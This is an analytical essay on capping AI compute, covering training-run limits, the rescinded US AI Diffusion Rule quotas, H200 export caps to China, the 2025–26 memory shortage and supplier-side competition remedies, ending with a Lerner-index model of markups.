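Writers on AI safety often use "compute cap" to mean a limit on a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. They measure runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a hard limit of 10²⁷ operations on the computing that goes into any model, and a speed limit of 10²⁰ operations a second on a model in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a much stricter draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Both proposals aim to prevent superintelligence,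 meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

A limit on the compute used in a single run does not limit how much compute a company can hold. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. At that speed, the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ in about a week. OpenAI could therefore finish more than 50 runs in a year, one after another, without breaking the limit. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.6% of the chips then operating worldwide, could break the limit with a single run lasting four months.

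A very strict limit on training runs might shrink the largest fleets indirectly, because chips would be worth less to companies that could not train big models on them. But companies would still want chips to run existing models for customers, which both proposals allow.

Other proposals limit the total supply of chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss an annual quota on chip production as a way to slow AI progress. They warn that it would raise prices, hurt buyers who already struggle to afford compute and discourage investment in factories. The government would also have no control over who got the chips, except that higher prices would exclude some buyers.

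A production quota could even make squeezes easier. In Pirrong's model of corners, a trader can corner a market with a smaller position when extra supply is more expensive to find, and a quota would make extra chips very expensive.

Sastry and colleagues also consider a "compute reserve", in which a government buys most or all of the leading chips at market prices and resells or rents them. The reserve could refuse to supply large numbers of chips to companies it had not vetted, so it could in effect cap any company's holdings. But it could do this only by becoming the dominant holder itself. They present the reserve as an option, not a recommendation, and acknowledge that it might give the officials who ran it too much power.

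### The AI Diffusion Rule

The January 2025 rule, formally called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the rule's aims as spreading American technology among friendly countries, keeping the most advanced training in the United States and stopping adversaries from getting chips, and does not include competition between AI companies among them.

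The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, had quotas, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025).

BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance, or TPP, which it calculated for each chip as:

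TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers it is handling. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform in a second, and it is doubled because each step involves two operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or about 15,800. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), archived in full by AGORA, allotted each country in the middle group 790 million TPP for 2025–27, which is about 50,000 H100s.

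| Who the ceiling applied to | Ceiling | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A middle-group country, 2025–27 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 |
| The same country after an agreement with the US government | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
| An authorised "national" company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million TPP | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
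| The same company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion TPP | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion TPP | 320,000 |
| An authorised "universal" company in any one country outside the allied group | 7% of its own AI compute | Depends on its fleet |
| The same company in all such countries together | 25% of its own AI compute | Depends on its fleet |
| A US "universal" company outside the United States | 50% of its own AI compute | Depends on its fleet |

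The rule came closest to capping individual firms with its ceilings for "national" companies. A company from any country not under an embargo could apply for national status if it met strict security standards. A company based in the middle group also needed its government to have an arrangement with the US government. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an authorised company's chips did not count towards the quota of the country where it installed them.

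But each ceiling applied to one company in one country, and the rule set no worldwide maximum. Hughes Hubbard gives the example of a firm in Mumbai that wants data centres in Kenya and Israel. It would have needed a separate authorisation, with its own ceiling, for each country. By 2027 the firm could have had 640,000 H100s in the two countries together. With authorisations in ten countries, it could have had 3.2 million.

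"Universal" companies, which had to be based in the United States or an allied country, had ceilings set as percentages of their own fleets, not as fixed numbers. Google, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, could have put up to 350,000 in Kenya, or 700,000 if it had doubled its fleet. A company with 100,000 chips could have put only 7,000 there. A company that owned 90% of the world's AI chips could have complied, as long as it kept most of them in the required locations.

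The percentages also applied only to chips a company owned. They would have restricted where OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute providers could build, but not how much compute either developer could rent.

The country quotas might have made it possible to corner the supply of chips within a single country. Buyers in each country had to share a quota of 50,000 chips, although authorised companies and orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs did not count towards it. Hughes Hubbard described the result as a race in which late buyers might find nothing left. To prevent hoarding of permits, the rule required applicants to submit a purchase order, and BIS would generally license only the quantity on it. But nothing in the quota itself stopped one importer from buying most of the 50,000 chips and renting them to everyone else at a high price. Competition from authorised companies might have kept that price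 down, but only in countries where they had chosen to build.

None of this took effect, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as one reason that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that officials were told not to enforce the rule and that the department planned a replacement. The quotas are therefore a detailed example of how to write a compute cap, but they provide no evidence of how a cap affects a market.

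### Limits on chip sales to China

The next caps came from negotiations over exports to China. In January 2026 BIS began considering applications to sell China Nvidia's previous-generation H200 chip and similar products such as AMD's MI325X. Sellers had to show that exports would not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to US customers. China could receive no more than 50% of the volume sold to American buyers, according to iTnews' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*.

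These conditions partly address a squeeze, since they are meant to stop Chinese orders from leaving American buyers short. Such a shortage was plausible, as iTnews reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. It also reported that strong demand from China and elsewhere was already raising the price of renting H200s in data centres.

Estimates of how many chips the 50% limit would allow differed widely. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, estimated about 2 million. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 900,000, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The limit also changes with another group's purchases, so neither Nvidia nor its customers could be sure of the number in advance.

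In March the administration was also considering a limit of 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips for each Chinese buyer. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that AMD's comparable chips would count towards the same limit, so a company could not have doubled its allowance by buying from both suppliers. The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer* added that Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia they wanted more than twice the limit, and that total sales could still reach a million. Reaching a million would have taken at least 14 buyers, but most applications came from a few very large companies. A cap per customer can therefore either spread chips among more companies or leave part of the total unsold, depending on whether smaller buyers have the money and the permits.

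In July, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. In August, Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Their US licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each, but Beijing was approving every purchase and keeping most of the chips off the mainland, largely in Hong Kong.

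As of August 2026, two governments were capping the same companies' purchases of particular foreign chips, and the Chinese cap was tighter. Neither cap counted Huawei's chips, older Nvidia stock or capacity rented abroad, so ByteDance could reach its H200 limit and still enlarge its total holdings. Enforcement was also uncertain. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told iTnews that Chinese companies had found ways around earlier restrictions.

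### The argument from concentrated power

The case for capping a company's share of compute begins with the fear that controlling compute will bring political power as well as high profits. Sastry and colleagues note that a few organisations have far more compute than universities, start-ups and community projects, and that narrowing the gap may become important if power is becoming too concentrated. Scher and colleagues think a private company will probably build superintelligence if nobody intervenes, leaving one to ten people in control of it with little public oversight. Those people might gain enough economic and military power to make their position permanent.

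*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries without their own leading models will have to buy from the United States or China. The supplier could then copy their data, withhold its best systems or cut off service. Low prices would not prevent any of these harms. A company or government that had sold compute cheaply for years could still ruin a customer by refusing to renew its contract.

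This fear gives a better reason to act in advance than commodity markets do. Pirrong's case for penalties depends on a court being able to make the offender pay for the damage. No court could do that if a company or government had used AI to put itself beyond the reach of the law. Sastry and colleagues recommend compute controls only for risks that justify prevention, and a permanent seizure of power would clearly qualify. It is harder to show that such a seizure is likely enough to justify a cap, and that a cap would prevent it.

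Writers who fear concentrated control of compute tend to recommend strengthening smaller players or restricting how compute is used, rather than capping any one actor's share. Van Beek (2025) wrote *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He argues that large technology companies should not have "dominant control over AI" and asks for tougher enforcement of competition law. Sastry and colleagues point to publicly funded compute for researchers. Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized countries to pool their resources. Scher and colleagues want to stop everyone from building superintelligence.

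A share cap would also leave much of the danger in place. A 20% cap guarantees at least five holders, and a 10% cap at least ten. Even the 10% cap would do little to address the worry that ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, because ten chief executives could still hold 10% each.

Building a breakthrough system also does not necessarily require a large share of compute. OpenAI was already among the leaders at the end of 2025, with a share well below a 20% cap.

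The cap would do more to reduce dependence on a single company. A customer that loses one supplier could turn to the four others, if they have spare chips and can run the customer's software. But if all five suppliers are American, the countries Abecassis and colleagues worry about gain little, because the US government could order all five to stop serving them.

### Scale, investment and foreign rivals

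One objection to any cap is that advanced AI needs enormous amounts of compute in one organisation. Abecassis and colleagues explain that the cost of serving a model rises with the number of users, but the cost of training it is the same however many users it has. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the cluster of chips behind it will cost $20.6 billion. If that cluster were split equally among ten companies, they might all have too little compute to train such a model.

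Abecassis and colleagues expect the same economics, high training costs and low serving costs, to produce a market in which one company takes most of the business. Supporters of a cap could therefore accept everything the group says about scale and conclude that a cap is more urgent.

Scale is a strong objection to small caps, and to fixed numbers that nobody updates, but a weak one to a cap of 20%. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) projected that a leading run in 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, more than the 16 million or so operating at the end of 2025. But if the total kept tripling each year, it would reach 144 million by the end of 2027. A 20% cap would then allow 29 million, while a 1% cap would allow only 1.4 million.

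The effect on investment is harder to judge. A company that has reached a share cap can grow only as fast as everyone else. If it owns 20 of the world's 100 units of compute and the cap is 20%, it may buy one more unit only after others have bought four. For a cap of s, others must add (1 − s)/s units for each unit the capped company adds. If the others cannot raise the money, the company must stop buying even if customers are waiting, and chip factories lose its orders. Rivals could also deliberately hold it back by delaying their own purchases.

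When chips are scarce, most of the chips that a share cap stops the largest company from buying will go to other buyers, so factories will sell about as many as before. Sastry and colleagues' warning about lost investment was about a production quota, which is designed to reduce total sales. A share cap would reduce total investment mainly if only the largest companies could pay for the next round of factories and data centres, which may well be true of the most expensive projects.

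A fixed ceiling, like the Diffusion Rule's country quotas, would let a company know whether it was within the limit, but the market is growing so fast that the ceiling would soon be out of date.

Other critics fear that caps will help rivals abroad. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States alone paused AI development, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They use this estimate to argue for a global agreement, but it is also evidence against any national rule that slows the leading developers. A share cap is much milder than a pause, because it could leave the total number of American chips unchanged and spread them among more American companies. The country would lose ground only if its leading developer needed more chips than the cap allowed, or if the other American companies wasted the chips they gained.

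Export limits raise a different problem, because buyers may switch to suppliers outside the exporting country. iTnews reports that David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, thought selling advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei and others from catching up. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. American restrictions were only part of the cause, since Beijing had barred foreign accelerators from state-funded data centres and left H200 orders unanswered for eight months, so the fall is only limited support for Sacks's view.

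### Whether fewer holders are easier to supervise

The last objection is that splitting up compute would make AI harder to regulate. Belfield argues that governments can supervise the most advanced AI by focusing on 5–10 of the world's biggest companies, since nobody else can afford to build it. He would let companies accumulate large numbers of chips only if they accepted oversight. This limit on holdings depends on a company's conduct, so a company that complied could keep adding chips indefinitely.

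The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes supervision much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for banned training.

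According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors can easily find sites with 100,000 chips because of their buildings and electricity use, and sites with 10,000 are probably easy to find too. The researchers are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

This is a good reason to gather chips in a few places, but not to leave them with a few owners. The treaty would let private companies keep their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. If fifty companies owned the chips in one building, inspectors would still have one building to visit. Even a cap that split a company with a million chips into ten would leave fleets of 100,000, which Scher and colleagues consider easy to find if each is in one place. More owners would mean more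 accounts to check and more companies that might cheat, but a 20% cap would add very few owners.

The treaty would also create new controls over supply. A technical body would have to approve every transfer of chips between or within countries, and could order operators to turn off chips whose use it could not verify. An executive council above it could limit the world's annual chip production. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China. They would have to agree unanimously on production limits, and either could veto the technical body's decisions, so neither country could easily use these powers alone. Together, they could restrict supply far more effectively than any trader or cloud company.

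Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared control as safeguards. They still think the risk of authoritarian rule is lower under the treaty than in an unrestricted race to superintelligence. That judgement depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive soon and how few people would control it. The treaty would also replace a handful of competing companies with two governments that could agree to ration everyone's compute, which would concern anyone mainly worried about access at a fair price.

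## The view that chip and memory suppliers, not holders of compute, control supply

The companies that own or rent the most compute, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, depend on a few firms that design AI chips, manufacture them and make their memory. A cap on holdings would not apply to those suppliers. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) describes this dependence in detail, as do the legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Both works are about competition policy in general, not caps on compute. If their account of who has the power is correct, a cap on holdings would restrict the wrong companies, because it assumes that the largest holders control supply.

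### Where the supply chain narrows

Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints the circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The next step is packaging, which places each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data. HBM is a fast, expensive form of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer and phone. The three big memory makers are Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

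Most of the shares below come from the OECD. The memory figures are from TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*, which cites the research firms TrendForce and Counterpoint.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Share | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | ASML | All | 2025 |
| GPUs for AI | Nvidia | Over 80% | 2025 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC | About 90% | 2024 |
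| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung | 83% of revenue | Reported November 2026 |
| All DRAM | Samsung and SK Hynix | 64% of revenue | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Over 60% | 2025 |

The OECD gives no shares for packaging, but notes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel now do more of it themselves for advanced chips.

Nvidia's share may have fallen since 2025 because Google has been adding its own TPUs quickly. But a customer who switches from Nvidia to a rival design will usually still depend on TSMC, whose management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology.

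An AI chip needs all of these parts. If TSMC makes 100 processors and the memory companies supply enough HBM for 80, only 80 finished chips reach data centres. Capping each cloud company at 20% of the world's compute would change who got those chips but not how many there were.

Suppliers can also influence who becomes a large holder. Nvidia has invested in the cloud company CoreWeave and agreed to buy its unsold capacity until 2032, which makes it much safer for CoreWeave to expand. The OECD warns that in a shortage, chip makers and cloud companies may serve their own projects and preferred partners first. But a supplier's favouritism can also spread compute more widely. Nvidia has good reason to want customers beyond the five hyperscalers, since several of them design chips to replace its own.

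These suppliers' large market shares mean that customers would have few alternatives if one of them cut supply or raised prices, as happened with memory in 2025 and 2026. Large shares do not prove that a supplier is abusing its position. The OECD points out that high profits may be the reward for expensive research, and that they encourage more of it.

### The memory shortage of 2025–26

The memory shortage began before most people noticed it. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), written for the investment firm Contrary, reports that DRAM stocks fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December. Micron raised its prices by 30% in September, when the big AI companies were settling their 2026 data centre budgets.

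On 1 October, Samsung and SK Hynix announced partnerships with OpenAI's data centre programme, Stargate. OpenAI (2025) described a plan to expand memory chip production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". A wafer start is one blank wafer entering production, and each wafer yields hundreds of chips. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* put this at around 40% of the world total.

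The 40% figure was misleading because, as Burch explains, it relies on projections of future capacity. A South Korean presidential adviser said that OpenAI was seeking the 900,000 wafers a month in 2029, and the 40% figure implies world output of 2.25 million a month. In February 2026, Burch put the combined capacity of Samsung and SK Hynix at about 1.3 million a month, so supplying OpenAI with 900,000 immediately would have taken 69% of their combined capacity.

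OpenAI had not bought anything either. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*, both agreements were letters of intent that did not oblige OpenAI to buy any chips or the suppliers to deliver them.

The first reported order was far smaller. In March 2026, Business Day's *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI's first in-house AI processor* (2026) cited a Korean newspaper's report that Samsung would supply up to 800 million gigabits (100 million gigabytes) of HBM in the second half of the year. By Burch's estimates, a wafer yields about 1,280 gigabytes of HBM, so the order would need roughly 78,000 wafers, or 13,000 a month. This is about 1.4% of the 900,000 in the letters, though it covers only one supplier and one type of chip. In November 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT's *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK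 hynix и TSMC* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had recently been in Korea discussing volumes and contract terms.

Prices rose much faster than OpenAI's orders. DRAM contract prices rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025. In January, TrendForce forecast a further 55–60% rise for the first quarter of 2026, and by early February it had raised that forecast to 90–95%, according to Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026). Knight's *NAND contract prices surge over 600% since September 2025, DRAM up ~400%* reports that by about May, DRAM contract prices were nearly 400% higher than in September 2025. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* gives DRAM revenue of nearly $200 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 369% on a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

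The companies that ran short of memory were mostly those that needed it for ordinary products. Burch reports that Honda adjusted its production schedule in January 2026, and that Chinese phone makers planned to build fewer handsets. Some PCs cost $800 to $1,500 more than in October 2025, and Sony was reportedly considering delaying its next PlayStation to 2028 or 2029. Micron decided to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to concentrate on larger customers. Even big PC makers with guaranteed allocations were quickly using up their stocks.

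This was a squeeze, even though it involved no futures contracts. A car company that has taken orders for cars but has not yet bought the memory for them is as exposed as a trader who has sold wheat without owning any.

### Deliberate control or excess demand

Burch suspects that OpenAI may have been cornering memory. Deliveries of 900,000 wafers a month would total 10.8 million in a year, but she estimates that a 10-gigawatt Stargate cluster would need only about 3 million. She suggests that one possible motive was to keep phones and laptops from getting enough memory to run AI models, because running models on those devices would have reduced demand for OpenAI's cloud services.

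Her sum contains an error that understates her case. She estimates that the cluster would need 3 million circuit boards at half a wafer each, which comes to 1.5 million wafers, or 14% of the supposed purchase of 10.8 million. The 10.8 million figure is a more serious problem, because it rests on treating letters of intent as a contract and a target for 2029 as current deliveries. OpenAI also had projects other than Stargate. The OECD lists a separate agreement, announced the same month, to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI was designing with Broadcom.

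OpenAI had only letters of intent, so it could not corner the market. It would also have struggled to pay for millions of surplus wafers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* reports that in 2025 the company failed to borrow on competitive terms for its own data centers. By September 2026 it was so short of computing capacity that it paused new sign-ups for its most expensive ChatGPT subscription.

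The letters may still have made the shortage worse by frightening other buyers. American cloud companies began bringing orders forward in late 2025, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). But Microsoft and Google had their own reasons to buy every chip they could, and Maruccia's *Samsung and SK Hynix are jacking up DRAM prices* reports that they were doing so. Prices and stocks were already changing before October, so the letters cannot have started the shortage.

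The case against the memory makers is stronger, because they did control supply. In January, TrendForce referred to their "disciplined output strategies". In October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that they were still restricting shipments, and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to fall by 30–50% for two or three quarters. Such a large fall in total output would be strange when prices were so high, so the forecast makes more sense if it refers to the memory left over for buyers without long-term contracts.

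Elon Musk, who wants memory for his own chip project, called some suppliers' prices "extortionate". Lee (2026), in *Musk's criticism of Samsung, SK's memory chip pricing*, asked the chip analyst Jim Handy about this, and he said that the market sets memory prices. A supplier that charged less than its rivals, he said, would sell its whole stock to the first bidder and have nothing left for its other customers. This explains why no single company cut its prices, but not why the three dominant suppliers together increased output so little. Because there are only three of them, how much they choose to produce largely determines the price.

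The type of memory that AI uses is part of the explanation. By Burch's figures, a wafer yields about 2,400 gigabytes of the ordinary DRAM in an AI server but only 1,280 gigabytes of HBM. Each wafer switched to HBM therefore produces about half as much memory, so total shipments can stagnate even when every factory is running at capacity. New factories take years to build, and Handy does not expect supply to catch up with demand before 2029 if AI spending keeps growing as planned.

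Memory makers are also expanding. *Korea's KRW800tn chip bet risks US fab pressure* (Lin, 2026) describes the largest semiconductor expansion plan in South Korea's history, which the president announced with Samsung and SK Hynix. A cartel trying to keep memory scarce would be unlikely to expand this much, although companies could announce factories now and build them slowly.

Consumers in California sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron on 25 June 2026, alleging that the memory makers had deliberately restricted supply and used the shift to AI memory as an excuse (Beebom's *RAM Makers Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron Hit with Lawsuit*). Samsung, SK Hynix's predecessor and others had earlier run a price-fixing cartel in DRAM, from 1998 to 2002. But the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement in this case, and federal courts have twice refused to infer one merely because the companies cut production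 at the same time (James 2026, *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*).

On present evidence, excess demand best explains the scarcity. The suppliers' market power probably made it worse, because memory makers that have been through earlier gluts have little reason to add capacity quickly while scarcity is so profitable. Each of the three memory makers can decide to hold back on its own, without an agreement that a court could punish.

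### Remedies aimed at suppliers

Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that shape the market in advance, because competition lawsuits take years and each deals with only one company's conduct. They draw on the law that has long governed railways, telephones and electricity. The OECD puts more weight on ordinary competition enforcement, including merger control.

Merger control lets an authority block a takeover or attach conditions to it before it happens. It could stop Nvidia from buying a promising rival. It can do little about companies that became dominant through their own growth, as TSMC did, and it may miss partnerships in which the investor takes only a minority stake. For example, Amazon invested a further $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud business as its primary training partner.

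Separation would go further and bar cloud companies from owning AI developers. Google would have to split its cloud business from Google DeepMind, and Amazon might have to sell its stake in Anthropic. A cloud company with no AI models of its own would have less reason to favour one developer when allocating scarce chips. But developers would lose some of their biggest investors, and Google would lose the savings from designing chips, data centres and models together.

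Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on these partnerships in January 2025. According to the OECD's summary, the staff warned that partnerships could affect other companies' access to compute and skilled engineers, make it harder for the AI developer to change cloud provider, and give the cloud company sensitive information that its rivals lack. These warnings are reasons to watch the partnerships, but they are not a finding that any cloud company had put its partner ahead of other customers. Documented examples of that would make the case for separation much stronger.

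A third remedy is a duty to serve all customers on equal terms. A cloud company or chip maker would publish its prices, charge everyone the same for the same service and serve anyone who could pay. This works well when supply meets demand. In a shortage, the supplier also needs a rule for dividing what it has, and the obvious one, sharing in proportion to orders, encourages customers to exaggerate their needs. Suppose two customers each need 100 chips and the supplier has 100. If both order 100, each gets 50. If one orders 300 instead, it gets 75 and the other gets 25. SK Hynix says its customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply, and nobody outside those companies can tell how much of that they need. A regulator would have to check customers' needs, as the CFTC does with hedgers.

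Regulators could also limit prices, as they do for some electricity companies. This would reduce memory makers' profits from scarcity, but it would not increase the supply of memory, and lower prices would make the queue of buyers longer.

Public compute means that a government builds data centres and rents them out, or gives researchers free access. A start-up could then turn to the government if a private supplier refused to serve it or charged too much. Narechania and Sitaraman see this as an addition to regulation rather than a replacement. But a public data centre needs the same Nvidia chips and Korean memory as a private one, so a government that started building in 2026 would have had to queue for them with other buyers. According to Semafor's *AI memory shortage puts pressure on governments to act*, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent company was already complaining in July of "near-chaotic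 lobbying" by countries that wanted memory.

### The problem of speed

Most of these remedies would arrive too late to help in a squeeze. American prosecutors won guilty pleas and large fines from members of the DRAM cartel between 2003 and 2006, after it had ended, and the European Commission did not fine its members until 2010. The Commission's case against Intel over rebates to computer makers took even longer. It fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, but the courts later annulled the finding, and the EU's highest court did not rule until 2024. In the recent shortage, DRAM prices rose nearly fivefold in about eight months, and the California lawsuit began only after most of that rise.

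Narechania and Sitaraman would answer that this is why they want rules in place beforehand. That is a good answer for the duty to serve on equal terms, which would already bind suppliers when a shortage began, though it could only share out the limited supply. Separation and public compute take years to carry out, and merger control applies only when somebody proposes a merger. These are remedies for lasting concentration, so failing to stop a sudden spike is no great fault in them, but nobody should adopt them for that purpose.

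A cap on owned chips or rented compute would not have helped Honda either, because the memory was not yet part of any AI chip.

### A cap on purchase commitments

The cap would have to apply earlier, to orders. A government could forbid any company to book more than, say, 20% of the world's DRAM for delivery in a given year. If world output reaches 2.25 million wafers a month, OpenAI could book at most 450,000 a month, half the figure in its letters.

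Whether a cap would have changed anything depends on whether it counted letters of intent. If it counted only binding orders, OpenAI would have stayed far below the limit. If it also counted letters, companies could replace them with vaguer announcements, and the cap would end up regulating what executives say about their plans. A less burdensome rule would require both sides to publish how much of a deal is binding and when deliveries start. Other buyers would then have known in October 2025 that OpenAI had not taken 40% of the world's memory. They might have panicked less, though they would still have faced falling stocks and rising prices.

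A cap per buyer also does not limit what several large buyers take together. Under a 20% cap, five companies could book the whole supply and leave nothing for makers of cars, phones and PCs. Some buyers also purchase on behalf of others. Nvidia, for example, needs HBM for the chips it sells to hundreds of customers, and with over 80% of the market for AI GPUs it would very probably exceed a 20% cap on HBM. It would then need an exemption like those that hedgers get from position limits, so the cap would not bind the largest buyer in the market.

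Long-term orders also help to end shortages, because a memory maker with guaranteed sales can risk building a factory. The OECD counts this among the benefits of such agreements. But the orders shut out everyone who did not sign early. Early in 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix were asking for quarterly contracts because they expected prices to keep rising. By July, *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts* (Han, 2026) described a rush to lock in supply for longer. In September, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reported that the new agreements would make the imbalance worse in 2027. By November, SK Hynix had effectively sold its output through 2029.

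A limit on sellers would deal with this more directly than a limit on buyers. If each memory maker had to keep 20% of its output unsold until the quarter of delivery, a car company without a long-term contract could bid for some of it. The price would stay high, though, because the car company would be bidding against AI companies. Memory makers would also have fewer guaranteed sales to help them finance new factories.

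## Whether a holder below the cap can still set the price

A limit on orders for memory, like a cap on chips or rented capacity, assumes that a company with a small enough share of a market cannot dictate the price. That depends on how easily buyers can do without the company, which can change within hours even if its share stays the same. The best evidence comes from electricity, which like compute is hard to store. Since retail competition began in Texas in 2002, state law has forbidden any company to own more than 20% of the generating capacity on the main grid, but according to the state's market monitor, the largest generator still raised prices.

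### How share and scarcity combine

A supplier that raises its price earns more on each sale but loses some sales. How many it loses depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers' purchases and rivals' output respond to price. If the elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5, buyers cut their purchases by 0.5% when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity of rivals' supply, f, is 2, rivals increase their output by 2% in response to the same price rise.

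Take a market of 100 units in which one large supplier sells 20 and many small rivals sell the other 80. When the price rises by 1%, buyers want e fewer units and the rivals offer 0.8f more, so the large supplier loses e + 0.8f of its 20 units. For a supplier with a share s, the percentage of its own sales lost is:

(e + (1 − s)f) / s

A 1% price rise adds 1% of the price to the profit on each unit the supplier still sells. Each unit it loses costs it P − c, where P is the price and c is the cost of supplying one more unit. At the most profitable price the gain and the loss are equal, which gives:

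L = (P − c) / P = s / (e + (1 − s)f)

L is the markup as a share of the price, which economists call the Lerner index. With a 20% share and elasticities of 0.5 and 2, L is 0.2/2.1, or about 10%, and a unit that costs the supplier $1 sells for $1.11. If the share stays at 20% but the elasticities fall to 0.2 and 0.1, L is 0.2/0.28, or about 71%, and the same unit sells for $3.50.

| Supplier's share | Markup in a loose market (e = 0.5, f = 2) | Markup in a tight market (e = 0.2, f = 0.1) |
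|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 17% |
| 10% | 4% | 34% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% |

A supplier with 5% of the tight market can add more to the price than one with 20% of the loose market. To hold the markup to 10%, a regulator would need a cap of about 21% in the loose market and 3% in the tight one. The formula gives no price for shares above about 27% in the tight market, because the supplier gains from every further price increase until buyers or rivals begin to respond more strongly.

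Elastic demand limits this kind of markup, but it raises the markup in the corners that Pirrong modelled, because the cornerer can then resell the surplus without the price falling much.

*Monopoly and Dominant Firms* (White 2013) traces the model behind the formula to the economist George Stigler and applies it to firms with more than half the market, such as Google in online search. The model fits only if the rivals are small companies that take the price as given. If they are few and large, each will consider how its own output affects the price.

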